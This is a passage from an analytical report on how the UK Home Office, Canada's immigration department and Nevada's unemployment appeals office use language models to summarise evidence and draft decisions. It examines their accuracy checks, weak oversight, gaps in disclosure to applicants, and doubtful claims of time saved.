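The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left these references out of the pilot version to keep the tool technically simpler. If a summary states that police arrested a man twice, a caseworker who doubts this has to search up to 50 pages of transcript for a second arrest that may not be there. Some users who were interviewed said they had saved little time because the summaries lacked references.

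### Specialists removed the worst summaries first

In the pilot, a technical specialist checked each summary for accuracy before a caseworker saw it. The specialists judged that 9% were inaccurate or had missing information. They removed these, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way.

The 9% figure is a useful measure of the model's output, at least as these specialists judged it. But because of the screening, the pilot tested a language model and a human checker together. The results on time saved, users' confidence and the apparent lack of harm to decisions are all for caseworkers who saw only summaries that had passed the check. The 23 minutes also do not seem to include the specialists' time.

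A member of parliament asked Norris what the Home Office was doing to keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers in live use. Norris pointed to the rule that caseworkers read all the evidence, to quality checks on interviews and decisions, and to the ministry's plans for evaluation and feedback. None of these would stop a bad summary before a caseworker reads it, so in effect the caseworker has taken over the specialist's job of filtering out bad summaries.

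The pilot did not measure how well caseworkers catch errors in the summaries. To measure this, the Home Office would have had to show some caseworkers summaries with known errors, which it could have done safely on closed cases. The rejected 9% of summaries would have been ideal for this test.

The evaluators explored over-reliance by interviewing users. None of the 11 people interviewed about the summary tool felt that a summary had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because people are often unaware of anchoring, and a document that orients a caseworker to a claim very likely has some influence on how she sees it.

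### The finding that decision quality did not change

The Home Office reported that neither tool appeared to improve or harm the quality of decisions, based on a dip sample scored in Calibre, its internal quality assurance system. Similar shares of decisions passed with and without each tool, and assessors did not attribute any failures in the summary pilot to the tool. The evaluation does not give the number of decisions sampled or the share that passed, so readers cannot tell how large an effect the comparison might have missed.

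Calibre scores run from 1 to 5. A decision that scores 1 or 2 has only minor errors and counts as satisfactory. A score of 3 means at least one significant error, such as a serious omission. A score of 4 means the decision has a "fail" error but its outcome is probably still correct, and a 5 generally means the outcome is probably wrong.

The inspectorate calculated in its June 2026 report that 1,630 of 3,040 sampled decisions (54%) from the 12 months to October 2025 were satisfactory. Another 40% had serious errors but probably the right outcome, and 6% probably had the wrong outcome. The Home Office's own figure for satisfactory decisions in the same period was 62%, and nobody could reconcile its figure with the inspectorate's. Both were well below the 75% target, which no core unit was meeting.

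The scores, like the decisions, may be unreliable. Senior caseworkers carry out a second layer of checks on the work of technical specialists, the type of staff who screened the pilot summaries. Only 38% of these checks on decisions were satisfactory, and several units were not doing them. An internal review had also found problems with Calibre's data after a version change.

In a separate exercise in 2025, the Home Office's Chief Casework Team examined 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 lacked enough evidence and were therefore likely to be incorrect. The sample was small, but the result is far worse than the 6% in the routine scores. It also shows that poor casework can lead to wrongful grants as well as wrongful refusals.

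So "no effect on quality" means that two groups did similarly well on a measure that the ministry has trouble reproducing. A moderate effect in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed. Assessors blamed no failures on the summary tool, but they may not have known when it caused one. If a caseworker overlooked the man's explanation for his muddled dates, an assessor could record that she had missed an important fact without knowing that the summary had left it out.

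The poor baseline also supports the case for the tools, since inexperienced caseworkers may need help. The Home Office quickly recruited over 800 caseworkers in 2023 without testing them for the skills the job requires. Between April 2024 and May 2025, caseworkers left at an annual rate of 42%, typically after about 11 months. A clear outline of a long interview could help caseworkers who are still learning what matters in a claim, but they are also less likely to notice what it omits.

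Time pressure could make this worse. In the inspectorate's survey, 84% of caseworkers thought senior managers prioritised quantity, and 2% thought they prioritised quality. Managers raised productivity targets in July 2025, the same month the search tool reached every caseworker. There is no evidence that one led to the other, but if higher targets use up the time a tool saves, caseworkers can't spend that time checking its output.

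Some facts never reach the transcript, so a summary cannot include them. Inspectors found cases in which caseworkers asked applicants to limit their answers or failed to explore important facts, and more than 80% of caseworkers who were interviewed or surveyed said they had too little time. A well-written summary may make an incomplete interview look thorough.

Future quality figures may be harder to interpret. The Home Office has proposed publicly reporting decisions that score 3 or 4 as "correct decisions with errors". Inspectors warned that this could increase the number of low-quality decisions that count as correct. A later evaluation that used the new label would miss the kind of damage a poor summary is likely to do, such as weakening the reasoning behind a decision without changing the outcome.

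### What inspectors found about AI

The inspectorate gathered its evidence between June and December 2025, before the full launch of the summary tool. Its findings on AI take up one paragraph and mostly concern the search tool, whose effectiveness and reliability it calls "varied". Many caseworkers did not know about the search tool. Managers blamed this on a clash with the launch of Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose AI assistant, which the Home Office does not allow caseworkers to use for asylum interviews or decisions.

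Inspectors found evidence that some staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in both interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these instances, but the report does not specify how many there were or how managers found them.

In the staff survey from the summer of 2025, 95 of the 252 caseworkers said they had used the search tool, six had used the summary tool, and 38 (15%) had used other AI tools for interviews or decisions. The published results don't name those other tools, so some of this use may have been legitimate. Still, an agency that evaluates only its approved tools may miss much of the AI text in its case files.

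Caseworkers had lukewarm opinions of the tools. When asked whether the AI tools they had used were accurate and relevant, 72 agreed, 21 disagreed and 45 were neutral. When asked whether the tools had made them more productive, 55 agreed and 38 disagreed. More people answered these questions than had used any tool, so the answers, especially the neutral ones, may not mean much. But caseworkers would probably have been more enthusiastic if the search tool routinely saved them 37 minutes a case.

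In a July 2026 court case, a judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of WIRED's reporting. WIRED did not establish whether either official tool was involved. Possible sources include the search tool and an unapproved chatbot, which would require different remedies.

### Checks on live summaries

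Specialists at the Home Office checked 203 live summaries between April and July 2026. 139 passed and 45 failed, according to freedom of information replies that Illingworth describes. The other 19 are unexplained. Summaries that fail or that a specialist flags go to a second review, and 30 of the 56 reviewed a second time failed that review.

Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports a failure rate of 22% at the first check, or 15% if only the second-review failures count. The campaigners call both rates significantly higher than the pilot's 9%.

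The 15% is probably the safer number to quote, but it is biased because the second review covered only summaries that had already failed or raised doubts. It could clear summaries that specialists had wrongly failed but could not catch those they had wrongly passed. The specialists also seem to have disagreed a lot. If all 45 initial failures went to the second review, at least 15 of them passed there, which suggests that the ratings depend partly on the reviewer.

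It is less clear that the tool got worse after the pilot, because the pilot and live use applied different tests. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or missing information. In live use, a summary fails if the specialist finds it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores it 2 or below for consistency with the facts. The live test is stricter in one respect, since an accurate summary can still fail for not being useful.

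It is looser in another respect, because a low score for relevance cannot fail a summary. Specialists score relevance, one of the marking form's five criteria, by whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. Suppose the man told the interviewer that an officer had threatened to kill him if he protested again. A summary that omits the threat could still match the transcript in everything it includes and help a caseworker get oriented in the case.

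A specialist who noticed the omission could fail the summary as not useful, but the form leaves that to her judgement. A summary that omits a threat to someone's life ought to fail automatically, and the Home Office could fix this by changing one rule on the form.

Open Rights Group says that the Home Office checked 0.3% of the summaries it generated. This is an estimate, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. The calculation divides the 203 summaries checked by about 70,000 cases, which is four months of cases at an average of 17,515 a month. It assumes that every case produced a summary.

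The assumption of 70,000 new summaries in four months looks doubtful, because the whole queue of cases awaiting an initial decision fell below 50,000 in November 2025, according to the inspectorate. If the real number was 20,000, the specialists checked about 1%. With either total, they checked a smaller share than the 2% of decisions that the Home Office aims to check routinely. The Home Office could settle the question by publishing the total.

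Open Rights Group's summary of findings also states that the generated summaries have no quality assurance, which seems inconsistent with its own figures on the 203 checks. A narrower complaint is justified, because the monthly quality check on casework covers whether the caseworker considered all the evidence but not the summary itself. Norris cited this check in a letter in June, and his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed six weeks later that it excluded the summaries, according to Illingworth.

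Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If even a few thousand summaries were in use and 15% of them were poor, caseworkers could have reported hundreds. They may have missed the errors, or noticed them but been too busy to report them. The Home Office would need to know which, because the first explanation would mean that human review was failing.

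### The search tool has no continuing accuracy checks

The search tool has weaker safeguards than the summary tool, though far more caseworkers had used it by the time of the inspectorate's survey. In April 2026 Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing it with the team that writes the country notes. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, Turley confirmed that this testing had stopped by August.

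A caseworker can check an answer by opening the country note, as the rules require. But a wrong answer about a country could affect many applicants, because caseworkers are likely to ask similar questions about the same nationality. For instance, if the tool tended to leave out a qualification about the treatment of protesters, it could weaken every claim like the man's.

Norris also told Parliament that the system logs all questions and that the logs can be audited. If the logs include the answers, specialists could compare the answers to the hundred most common questions with the notes. This would take little work, and they wouldn't have to read any interviews.

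### What applicants and the public can find out

The Home Office does not tell applicants when a caseworker has used either tool. Asked about this, Norris replied that the Home Office does not give claimants details of its processes or tools and that AI had not changed this. That position is harder to justify for a summary than for a spellchecker, because a summary restates the applicant's own evidence and may shape how a caseworker reads the rest of the file. Illingworth points out that applicants can correct the interview record but cannot see the summary made from it. Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* reports that lawyers commissioned by the campaigners consider the failure to tell applicants probably unlawful.

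In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a June briefing for Parliament, Alsherif and Deen (2026) criticised the training as a generic package called "AI for all". The minister had told Parliament about this package, but he had also said that caseworkers received comprehensive training on the search tool before its launch. He gave no details of that training and conceded that there was no standard operating procedure for using the tool. Alsherif and Deen add that caseworkers do not have to verify a summary against its source. Norris's rule that caseworkers read all the evidence doesn't quite address this, since they can read both documents without comparing them.

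Campaigners also complain that the Home Office did not apply the government's AI Playbook, its guidance on using AI safely. Norris replied that the ministry follows government guidance but that the pilots came before the Playbook. The pilots did come first, but the Playbook appeared in February 2025, five months before the search tool's full launch and more than a year before the summary tool's, so the ministry had time to apply it to both.

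Neither tool appears in the public register of government algorithms. The Home Office says that development began before registration became mandatory and that it is completing the records retrospectively. Other public bodies have registered tools that summarise text, among them the schools inspectorate, the courts service and the prosecution service, as Illingworth notes.

The Home Office carried out equality and data protection assessments before the pilots. In April, Tapp (2026) said in another written answer, *Asylum*, that the ministry intended to publish updated equality assessments once the summary tool was fully in use, but had not decided whether to publish the data protection assessments. By October, campaigners had obtained redacted versions of the data protection assessments. The Home Office has refused to release the prompt, the standing instruction that tells the model what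 to include in a summary, so outsiders cannot check whether the prompt encourages some omissions.

Freedom of information law has been of limited help. In June 2026, the Information Commissioner upheld the Home Office's refusal to release information about how it had evaluated the pilots (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The exemptions that applied protect policymaking and information supplied in confidence. The Commissioner is now investigating a separate refusal to release information about how staff use the tools and what training they received.

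### Time savings, inspections and a new model

Ministers have justified the tools mainly by the time they save. Open Rights Group questions whether they have saved time in practice. It found that the monthly average of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%.

These figures do not support ministers' claim that the tools save time, but they do not show that the tools slowed caseworkers down either. The number of people waiting for an initial decision halved in the year to June 2026, so caseworkers had fewer claims to decide, and the remaining claims may have been harder. The Home Office should be able to compare caseworkers who use summaries often with those who rarely do, or to repeat the logging exercise from the pilot.

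No independent inspection has been devoted to the tools. The Home Office has declined to commission an independent audit on the grounds that they are "still in early deployment and iteration", although they are available to every asylum caseworker. In October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny, the borders inspectorate asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its topics for the next year, but the inspectorate would not confirm whether it was considering the tools. The Home Office said that it regularly monitors their performance and had committed to publishing updated evaluations of the rollout.

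The ministry is also working on a third tool, an assistant that helps caseworkers write asylum letters. Norris mentioned it in November 2025 and again in March 2026, but did not say whether it would draft the reasons for a refusal. If it does, a caseworker could receive drafts of the applicant's account, the country information and the reasons for the decision. An omission in the interview summary might then reach the refusal letter without anyone checking the transcript.

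OpenAI has said it will retire GPT-4 in January 2027. If this includes the version the Home Office uses, the ministry will have to switch both tools to a different model. The new model may well write better summaries, but neither the pilot results nor the 203 live checks will show whether it does.

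## A Canadian immigration refusal that cited the wrong job duties

The Home Office does not tell asylum applicants when a caseworker has used a language model. Canada's immigration department disclosed its use of a model in a letter that refused an applicant permanent residence and misstated her job duties.

Kémy Adé is a French health scientist with a Sorbonne doctorate in the immunology of ageing. She was a postdoctoral research fellow and guest teacher at McMaster University in Ontario when Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) refused her application in late February 2026. The department said her duties did not match the Canadian work experience she was claiming, and listed those duties as "wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, programming and troubleshooting". *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), a newspaper column by an immigration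 lawyer, points out that Adé had never done this work and had not described it in her application.

In a disclaimer at the bottom of the letter, the department disclosed that it had used generative AI to help process the application. It added that an officer had checked everything the AI produced, and that the department had not used AI "to make or recommend a decision", according to the Toronto Star's account, which haroldbasset quotes in *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a post on the technology site Slashdot. The Star, which broke the story in March, believed this was the first time the department had explicitly mentioned generative AI in a refusal.

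Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, said he could not understand how any human could have made the decision. The department replied that a human officer had made it and that generative AI had played no role in the decision-making, according to Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian's permanent residence application* (2026), whose headline misstates her nationality. Vukelic asked the department to reconsider, and it reopened the file. None of the published accounts reports a new decision or a court challenge.

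### Where the wrong duties could have come from

Vukelic said that the system had "hallucinated" the job description, and the Slashdot headline presents this as fact. The department has not confirmed any cause, and at least four could explain the error.

The model may have invented the duties when an officer asked it to summarise Adé's work. Checking this would require the officer's instruction, the documents the tool read and the text it returned. If the wiring appears in the output and nowhere in the input, the model made it up. Running the same request again would prove less, because a model can make an error once and not repeat it. Pure invention would be a little surprising, though, because invented content usually suits its context. A model embellishing an immunologist's reference letter would be more likely to add laboratory work than robot panels.

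The text may instead have come from another applicant's file, for instance because someone misfiled an electrician's reference letter or pasted from the wrong window. That would also be a privacy breach. The department could check by searching its other files for the phrase, starting with those the same officer handled that day. Fault would be harder to assign if the misfiled letter was in Adé's own file, because the model may have summarised it faithfully, and an officer who checked the summary against the file would have found a match.

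A wrong occupation code is another possibility. Canada's National Occupational Classification lists the typical duties of each occupation, and officers compare an applicant's duties with the list. A writer at Moving2Canada, an immigration advice site, thinks the department referred to a completely different occupation from the one Adé had used, though she concedes that she may be missing information. The classification is public, so anyone who has the letter can check whether the wording comes from it. But a wrong code would not fully explain the letter. According to most press accounts, the department presented the wiring as Adé's own work, and a code supplies only the typical duties that officers compare with an applicant's.

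Or the officer may have put the wrong job duties in the letter herself and used AI only for something harmless, such as tidying the prose. The letter's edit history would show who added them and when.

A false statement by itself is weak evidence of AI. In November 2026 the Federal Court overturned a decision by Canada's refugee tribunal, which is separate from IRCC, because the tribunal had quoted words that appear in no Federal Court ruling. The tribunal had used the quotation to settle the central question, whether criminal harassment counts as a serious crime under the Refugee Convention. *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that although the quotation looks just like a hallucination, the judge found its origin "completely unclear", the applicant's own lawyer blamed carelessness, and the tribunal tells its members not to use AI. The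 judge could send the case back without knowing the cause, and a court could do the same for Adé, but the department needs to know the cause to prevent the next error.

The officer's notes would probably help most in finding where the mistake entered. If they discuss immunology while the letter describes robot panels, the mistake entered when somebody wrote the letter. If the notes mention robot panels too, the officer decided the case on the wrong facts. According to IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* (2025), the department now sends these notes with most permanent residence refusals, but it began doing so only on 26 May 2026, three months after it refused Adé.

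### How the department's policy on generative AI changed

For years the department had assured ministers and Parliament that it did not use generative AI in decisions. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2024), a September 2024 briefing for the immigration minister, states that the department does not allow tools such as ChatGPT "in support of decision-making on client applications". In November 2024 the government gave Parliament a slightly narrower assurance, reproduced on openparliament.ca, that the department did not use any "external" generative AI tools for this purpose. By then the department had drafted internal guidance on generative AI in application processing. Employees could use ChatGPT and Copilot for tasks such as drafting emails, as long as they did not enter personal information.

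The word "external" did not rule out an in-house tool, and the department launched one, IRCC Assistant (Beta), in early 2026. The chatbot helps employees write, edit, summarise and analyse. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), which the minister's office received on 12 February, describes it as safe for handling information. The note repeats the 2024 ban and, in the next point, lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among the technologies in use, but it does not specify what is summarised. No published account identifies the tool involved in Adé's case.

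The department published its first AI strategy the same month. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* sorts uses of AI into three tiers:

- **Everyday**, low risk: "administrative tasks not part of the decision-making process", including creating summaries and producing documents.
- **Program**, medium risk: tools that inform officers, for example by identifying anomalies or flagging simple files for quick approval. These tools may not refuse an application or recommend refusing one.
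- **Experimental**, high risk if adopted: uses that the department will study but has no current plans to adopt.

The department also promises to identify which system produced any AI output and to validate that output rigorously against reliable sources. Adé's disclaimer may be an early attempt to identify AI output in this way. If a model did produce the wrong duties, the department broke its promise to validate the output.

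The strategy puts all summaries in the low-risk tier, regardless of subject. That seems fair for its own example of an everyday summary, which is for staff who handle freedom of information requests. But Adé's application depended on her job duties, so a summary of them would carry much the same risk as a summary of an asylum interview. Bellissimo (2026), an immigration lawyer, made a similar objection in *Drawing the Line* a month before the Star's report. He welcomed the tiers as progress but argued that case summaries and refusal templates can shape the reasoning even when a human signs the decision.

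The department's defence in Adé's case depends on separating processing from deciding. If a model wrote the passage about her duties before the officer decided, it supplied information on which the decision was based. If it wrote the passage afterwards, the officer must have had another reason for refusing her, and the letter gave Adé the wrong reason to contest. The separation holds only if the AI text had nothing to do with the duties, and the department could say so if that were true.

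IRCC's public position has not changed since the story broke. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that the department says officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application, and that it cites its public AI register and impact assessments as evidence of transparency. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, a public list of its processing tools, includes tools for automated approvals, triage and fraud detection but no generative AI. An applicant who read the list would reasonably conclude that language models had no part in her case.

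### Chinook and standard-form reasons

The list does include Chinook, a Microsoft Excel tool that lawyers have fought over for years. Officers use it to process visitor, study and work permit applications. It gathers information they would otherwise have to find on several screens of the main case system, and it helps them prepare reasons. In *CIMM* (2024), a briefing for the parliamentary immigration committee, IRCC reports that a sample study in December 2020 found efficiency gains of 18 to 30%, and insists that Chinook contains no AI and makes no recommendations.

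According to The Logic's *Immigration department's internal playbook reveals vision for use of AI*, employees created Chinook without legal oversight, and lawyers found the resulting refusals hard to understand, let alone challenge. The department expected to finish an impact assessment of Chinook in autumn 2023, but its public list still showed the assessment as "in progress" in mid-2026.

Lawyers mainly complained that the reasons were generic. Moayyed, an immigration lawyer who had represented several hundred applicants over a couple of years, describes in Canadian Lawyer's *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools* clients who filed very complete applications and received refusals unrelated to their evidence. So refusals that ignored the applicant's file were a familiar problem in Canada before the department began using language models.

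*Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reviews how the Federal Court has handled these refusals. Applicants who challenged the tool itself lost. In *Haghshenas* (2023), the applicant argued that AI had contributed to the refusal of his work permit, but the judge said the question was whether the decision was reasonable, whatever software the officer had used. In *Raja* (2023), the applicant lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had made the officer overlook anything.

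Applicants did better when they challenged the officer's reasons. The officer's notes in *Safarian* (2023), a study permit case, were mostly boilerplate that appeared to come from Chinook. The judge said that standard wording is not automatically improper, but he set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical. The applicant in *Khosravi* (2023) had explained her study plan and career change in some detail, but the officer's reasons did not address this. The court found the decision inadequate without deciding whether Chinook had caused the problem.

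These rulings would help someone in Adé's position, who could challenge the reasons without proving that a model had written them. They may offer less protection as language models improve. Boilerplate suggested that an officer had not considered the evidence, because it could have fitted almost any applicant. A language model can easily write reasons that mention the applicant's study plan, name her previous employer and explain why neither is persuasive. Such reasons would appear to engage with the evidence even if the officer had barely looked at it. Adé's refusal was also specific, but the details were so wrong that she noticed at once.

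### What the disclaimer made possible

The disclaimer let Adé and Vukelic question where the mistake had come from, and Vukelic could ask what the officer had seen and how anyone could have verified it. Without the disclaimer, they would probably have assumed that a careless officer had mixed up two files, and the public would not have learned that generative AI had any part in processing the application. Adé did not need the disclaimer to spot the error, because she knew she had never built a robot panel, and such an obvious mistake might have persuaded the department to reconsider the application anyway.

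Knowing that the department had used a tool could matter more in a court challenge. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, observes that applicants have to show how technology affected their case but often cannot get the information they need. A disclaimer establishes that the department used generative AI, but it does not help applicants much in showing that effect unless it also identifies the tool, the passages it generated and the documents it processed.

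Some of that material may no longer exist by the time a court asks for it. Chinook stores no data, and officers record their decisions in the main case system. In *Mehrara* (2024) the Federal Court overturned a refusal because the officer had not answered detailed evidence about the applicant's career. The court did not need the material Chinook generated to decide the case, but the judge cautioned that systematically deleting such material may not be best practice. In a case like Adé's, the deleted material could include the only evidence of whether the model invented the duties or copied them from somewhere.

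The disclaimer also hurt the department by encouraging people to blame the AI before anyone had established the cause. With Adé's consent, the department could correct that impression by publishing what it found when it reopened the file. If it instead drops disclaimers to avoid bad publicity, later applicants will have less information about how their applications were handled, which will matter most when errors are harder to see. If a summary had left out a year of Adé's research, for example, the department might have told her only that she had too little experience, and she would have had no obvious reason to suspect the summary.

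Canadian courts already expect more openness from lawyers. Karas describes *Hussein* (2025), in which an applicant's lawyer relied on an AI research tool that had invented court rulings, and did not admit using it until the Federal Court had asked several times. The court held that lawyers must disclose their use of generative AI, that a human must verify the output, and that this lawyer's conduct warranted a costs penalty. In its disclaimer to Adé, the department also disclosed its use of generative AI and said that the output had been verified. But Adé could not check the officer's verification without seeing the generated text and what the officer had compared it with, whereas a judge can look up a lawyer's citations.

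## Draft rulings for unemployment appeals in Nevada

Nevada bought a language model specifically to recommend decisions in unemployment appeals. When someone appeals a ruling on their benefits, the Google system reads the record of the hearing and drafts a decision, including the outcome, for an official called a referee to sign. No other well-documented tool comes so close to writing the whole decision. Canada's immigration department, by contrast, told Kémy Adé that generative AI had not made or recommended the decision in her case.

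### From the hearing to the signed ruling

An appeal starts when one side objects to the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's (DETR) decision on a claim. A referee holds a hearing where both sides present evidence and testimony, then issues a written decision within 30 days, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The new system does most of the writing. Hearings take place on Zoom, and the model receives a transcript and the case documents, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*.

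The software also searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals, and gives the model the passages that seem relevant. Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reports that the draft recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim. The referee signs the draft if they agree with it; otherwise they revise it, and DETR investigates the discrepancy.

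Drawing on earlier appeals should make rulings more consistent, but it can also repeat old mistakes. If DETR adds newly signed rulings to the database, an error that one referee misses could support later drafts.

Nevada's process has one advantage over the Home Office's. Carl Stanfield, DETR's head of IT, told Route Fifty that the referees who check the drafts took part in the hearings, so "they know what they're looking for". A referee who remembers the claimant holding up a text message may notice that the draft doesn't mention it. She also heard the witnesses, while the model has only a transcript, which may contain errors and won't convey much about how they answered.

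*Transforming Public Service*, Nevada DETR's entry for a 2025 government technology award, says the tool frees referees to focus on work such as judging whether witnesses are credible. But when a worker and her manager give conflicting accounts, a draft that recommends an outcome usually already relies on one account over the other. A referee who wrote down her own view at the end of the hearing could compare the draft with it. DETR has not said whether referees do this.

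### The contract and its price

State officials approved the contract in August 2024. The Nevada Board of Examiners' *Public Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2024) describes a deal worth up to $1,025,750, paid entirely from federal funds, with Carahsoft, which resells Google's services. DETR bought the service under an existing statewide contract for cloud computing, so it did not ask other companies for quotes. DETR said it needed the service because appeals had been backlogged since the pandemic and the appeals division did not have enough staff.

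The form also lists the length of the contract as minus 31 days, probably because someone entered the wrong year for the board meeting. The error remained after seven recorded approvals.

The maximum equals four quarterly payments for development and support, so it covered about a year's work. By October 2024, *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (Edelman, 2024), a law journal post, put the cost at roughly $1.38 million. In March 2026, The Nevada Independent reported a total price of $2.6 million, of which the state had spent about $1.1 million. The published accounts do not explain the increase, though the project had clearly taken much longer than planned.

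### Tests on old appeals

The contract required a 90% success rate, measured by how often state workers judged the system's decision correct. DETR tested the tool on old appeals, where a mistake could not cause anyone to lose benefits, and delayed the launch when the accuracy was too low.

A 90% score would be hard to interpret because DETR has not published the number of appeals in the final tests, who marked the drafts or whether the markers formed their own view before reading them. Reading a persuasive draft first may sway a marker towards its conclusion, as it may sway a referee in live use. It is also unclear from the public description of the standard whether a draft with the right outcome but a bad explanation counted as correct.

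A test on a small number of cases also gives an imprecise success rate. Gizmodo reported that DETR ran "dozens of tests" before signing the contract. If it had tested 50 appeals and the tool had got 45 right, the true success rate could plausibly have been from about 79% to 96%. The mix of cases also affects the score. If referees uphold 70% of the agency's original decisions, a program that upheld every one would score 70% without using any evidence, and all of its errors would hurt people who should have won their appeals.

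Suppose the tool is right 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 drafts, 100 would be wrong, and if referees corrected half of those, the agency would issue 50 wrong rulings. DETR has not published how often referees make mistakes on their own or how often they correct the tool's, so nobody outside the agency can tell whether that is better or worse than referees working alone. Colorado, by contrast, compared caseworkers with and without its tool in a randomised trial.

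Without test results from Nevada, critics have relied on general research, especially a 2024 study by researchers at Yale and Stanford in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or misleading answers 17 to 33% of the time. Those tools are now old, and answering legal research questions is a different task from drafting a ruling on a known set of documents. The study is a reason to demand test results from Nevada, but its error rates are a poor estimate of what those results would be.

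The tests showed that the tool sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law and that it did not gather information from all the documents in an appeal. Christopher Sewell, DETR's director, told The Nevada Independent that the agency had fixed both problems.

A referee can catch a wrong citation by opening the statute, but a missed document is harder to catch. The reliability of the fix depends on why the document was missed. If the software failed to pass some documents to the model, engineers can correct that and check the fix by counting the documents that go in. If the model received the documents but overlooked some of their contents, better instructions might reduce the problem, but it could return with a different kind of file.

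### A late launch and early claims of success

DETR's discussions with Google began with a sales call in 2023. In mid-2024, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* reported that officials hoped to use the tool to speed up appeals that summer. In March 2026 the launch was still a few weeks away, and Sewell said teaching the system to make accurate rulings was "taking a lot longer than we thought".

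Yet in May 2025 Stanfield was already telling Route Fifty that work which used to take a referee hours "now takes five minutes", and according to the article, the project had helped nearly clear the backlog. The tool cut decision times by up to 75% and "significantly improved" consistency, according to an award entry from the same year, but the entry includes no accuracy figures or measure of consistency. These claims may come from tests or limited early use, but they can't be results of the full rollout, which had not happened yet.

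The backlog figures make the credit given to the tool look especially doubtful. DETR had more than 40,000 pending appeals when Sewell took over in 2023. By September 2024, a month after the state approved the contract, he put the number below 5,000. Referees must have cleared most of the backlog without the tool, and the emergency that had justified buying it was over by the time it launched.

DETR had rolled out the tool by the time Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, criticised it in *Wrong answers, faster* (2026), an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent. No published figures show how many appeals it has handled since then, how often referees have edited or rejected its drafts, or how many of the resulting rulings were later reversed. DETR should be able to produce some of these numbers easily, because it said it would investigate every disagreement between a referee and a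 draft. A governance committee was also supposed to check the live system every quarter for invented content and bias.

### How much time the drafts save

Officials have usually said that AI cuts the time for a ruling from hours to five minutes. In 2024 Stanfield said a ruling took three hours on average without AI. By 2026 the agency gave a range of 10 minutes to several hours, depending on the case's complexity.

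The five minutes originally included the referee's work. In 2025 Stanfield estimated two minutes for the draft and three to five for checking it. In March 2026 a DETR spokesperson said that human review could add 10 to 30 minutes to the five-minute process. The agency has not explained why its estimate of checking time rose, but the faults it found in testing would justify the increase.

With the newer figures, a ruling takes 15 to 35 minutes in total. The saving then depends mostly on how long the ruling would have taken by hand:

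| Time without AI | With a 10-minute review | With a 30-minute review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes longer | 25 minutes longer |
| 30 minutes | 15 minutes saved | 5 minutes longer |
| 1 hour | 45 minutes saved | 25 minutes saved |
| 3 hours | 2 hours 45 minutes saved | 2 hours 25 minutes saved |

The referee can do something else while the model writes, so she spends five minutes less than the table suggests. Even so, the tool saves her no time on a ten-minute ruling. Dismissals because the claimant missed the hearing are probably often in this group, and a standard template would be enough for them.

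Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the agency would get its time savings only "if the review is very cursory". That claim is right for short cases but too strong for long ones, where a half-hour review could still save more than two hours.

Half an hour may not be enough to review the draft in a long case. According to Stanfield, a hearing can last up to five hours. At an ordinary speaking pace, the transcript would run to about 45,000 words and take around three hours to read. A referee who spends 30 minutes on the draft is therefore relying on her memory and the passages she looks up. If she reads the whole transcript and opens every exhibit to check that the draft omits nothing, she repeats much of the work the tool was meant to remove. She still saves the time it takes to find the law and write the text, but that is far less than the saving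 officials advertise.

Faster writing also shortens only one part of a claimant's wait. If she waits three months for a hearing, cutting the time it takes to write the ruling to half an hour does not get her paid much sooner. She benefits more if DETR uses the time saved to hold hearings earlier than if it employs fewer referees.

### Why a wrong finding is hard to undo

A claimant who loses before the referee can appeal to the Board of Review and then to court, but each step gives her less opportunity to dispute the facts. Under section 612.515 of the Nevada Revised Statutes, the Board must hear her appeal if the referee reversed or modified the agency's original decision. If the referee upheld it, the Board can choose whether to hear her, so a claimant refused by both DETR and the referee has no right to Board review. When the Board takes a case, it may decide it on the existing evidence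 alone.

Under *NRS 612.530* in the Nevada Revised Statutes, a court must accept the Board's findings of fact if evidence supports them and there was no fraud, and it can consider only questions of law. The Nevada Court of Appeals applied this rule in July 2024 in *Ost v. State of Nevada Department of Employment, Training & Rehabilitation*, published by FindLaw. The department had ordered Frederick Ost to repay $9,096. He missed his telephone hearing and said he had not seen the notice in time. He wanted the court to review the facts of his claim, but it refused.

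Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, warned in Gizmodo that a court may be unable to overturn a decision based on a fact the model made up. Courts have slightly more power to do so than this suggests, because a finding needs support from evidence that a reasonable person could accept. If a draft mentions a resignation letter that never existed and nothing else in the record supports the finding, the claimant has a good argument, provided she notices the error and reaches court.

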